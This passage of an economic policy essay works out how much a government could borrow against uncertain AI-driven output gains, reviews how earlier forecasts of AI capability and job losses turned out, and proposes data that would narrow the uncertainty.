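In the worked example, a government borrows against a possible gain of 5 percent of GDP a year. Let p be the chance that the gain comes and T the number of years until it starts. At a real return of 3 percent, the permanent-income rule allows

yearly spending = p × 5 / 1.03^T

The table shows this spending and the debt after T years if the gain never comes, both as a percentage of GDP.

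| Chance of the gain | Starts after 3 years | Starts after 10 years | Starts after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.5, debt 1 | 0.4, debt 4 | 0.3, debt 7 |
| 25 percent | 1.1, debt 4 | 0.9, debt 11 | 0.7, debt 19 |
| 50 percent | 2.3, debt 7 | 1.9, debt 21 | 1.4, debt 37 |
| 75 percent | 3.4, debt 11 | 2.8, debt 32 | 2.1, debt 56 |

In this calculation, spending falls by about 40 percent if the gain arrives in 20 years instead of 3, and by 80 percent if the chance of the gain falls from 50 to 10 percent. Halving either the size of the gain or its probability halves spending, while delay alone would have to be about 23 years to have the same effect. The size of the gain, which economists debate, therefore matters more here than its date, which the public argument about AI is mostly about.

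Dates matter a good deal for the debt, though. If the odds of a gain are even and a government borrows for 3 years without getting one, it owes 7 and pays 0.2 a year in interest. If it borrows for 20 years without a gain, it owes 37 and pays 1.1 a year. If it had expected the gain after 3 years and kept spending 2.3 a year for all 20, it would owe about 61.

The survey allows a rough estimate of realistic values. At the average federal tax rate of 20.6 percent, output has to be about 24 percent higher than it would otherwise be before the treasury collects an extra 5 percent of GDP. If growth ran at the 3.5 percent a year that economists expect under rapid progress, instead of the roughly 2 percent that official forecasters typically expect, the extra revenue would take about 15 years to reach that level. At the 5.3 percent that the AI staff expect, it would take about 7 years.

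The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. With that probability and a 15-year wait, the formula allows about 0.45 percent of GDP a year. With a 50 percent chance and the AI staff's growth rate, it allows about 2.0 percent, and most of the difference comes from the higher probability. With a 15-year wait, the figure would still be 1.6 percent.

In the American economy, 0.45 percent of GDP is roughly $140 billion a year, more than twice the $59 billion it would cost to support the 3 million displaced people in Dynan and colleagues' scenario. This comparison leaves out precaution and the interest on existing debt, and it assumes Congress sets the gain aside for this purpose. But it suggests that a government need not wait for forecasters to agree about AI before borrowing to support a group of that size.

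### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI capability have been wrong in both directions, usually by about a year or less. Bloom and colleagues measured a seven-month doubling trend that implied a time horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026. METR reported up to 27 hours, which the old trend would have reached about 13 months later. The comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks, but in the worked example a gain that arrives a year early raises yearly spending by only 3 percent.

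Others expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025. Progress that year was only somewhat faster than before, and models passed 8 hours about six months after that date.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. After a new model reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure was much closer to the January forecast than to the revised one, although a harder set of tasks may explain part of the difference. Cotra had also warned that measurements were becoming unreliable, and the 95 percent confidence interval around the February figure ran from 5 to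 66 hours.

Forecasts of job losses have done much worse. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, which warned that computers and automation were breaking the link between work and income and called for a guaranteed income for everybody. Unemployment fell from about 5 percent that year to 3.5 percent in 1969. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what computers could do, but many readers took it as a forecast of unemployment. American employers have added more than 20 million jobs since 2013.

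These failures suggest that predictions of mass unemployment deserve the least trust. Forecasters have missed the date of a new capability by months, but they have been wrong about whether mass unemployment would follow at all. Superforecasters offer limited help with that question, because they proved themselves mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a few years. The current warnings may still be right, because computers can now draft a contract or answer a complaint, which they could not do in 1964.

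### Evidence that would narrow the range

AI companies could publish more of what they know. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic's speed-up, saying it could help other developers. Naam wants Anthropic to release figures like OpenAI's on how often its agents finish real work. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on whether stronger people did the harder tasks. That is the one bias that could still change the doubling time.

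All of this would improve forecasts of capability, but most of the disagreement among experts is about economic effects. Comparing employers that adopted AI early with similar ones that did not would give better evidence on those effects. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Karger and colleagues cite, made a similar comparison. It found that young people's employment had fallen in exposed occupations, as in the United States, but the fall was not strongly linked to whether a worker's own employer had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused part of it. A government could run this comparison every year by asking employers about their use of AI and matching the answers to payroll tax records. If firms that adopted AI increased their sales while their total wages fell, the chance of both large job losses and large profits would be higher than the economists assume.

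Repeating the survey would help too. Because respondents gave separate forecasts for each scenario, researchers can check in 2030 which scenario came closest and whether the economy grew as respondents had forecast for it. A related project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts every month for three years, so it should show whose forecasts are reliable much sooner than Chile's copper panels can.

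The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, could help show within a few years which of the two main views is right. If AI could do nearly all of the projects but the earnings of people who do similar work barely moved over the next three years, Kapoor and colleagues would look right about the pace of change. If those earnings fell sharply within a year, a government should raise its estimate of how fast other office workers will need support. It would still have to estimate separately how much of the gain from automation it could tax.
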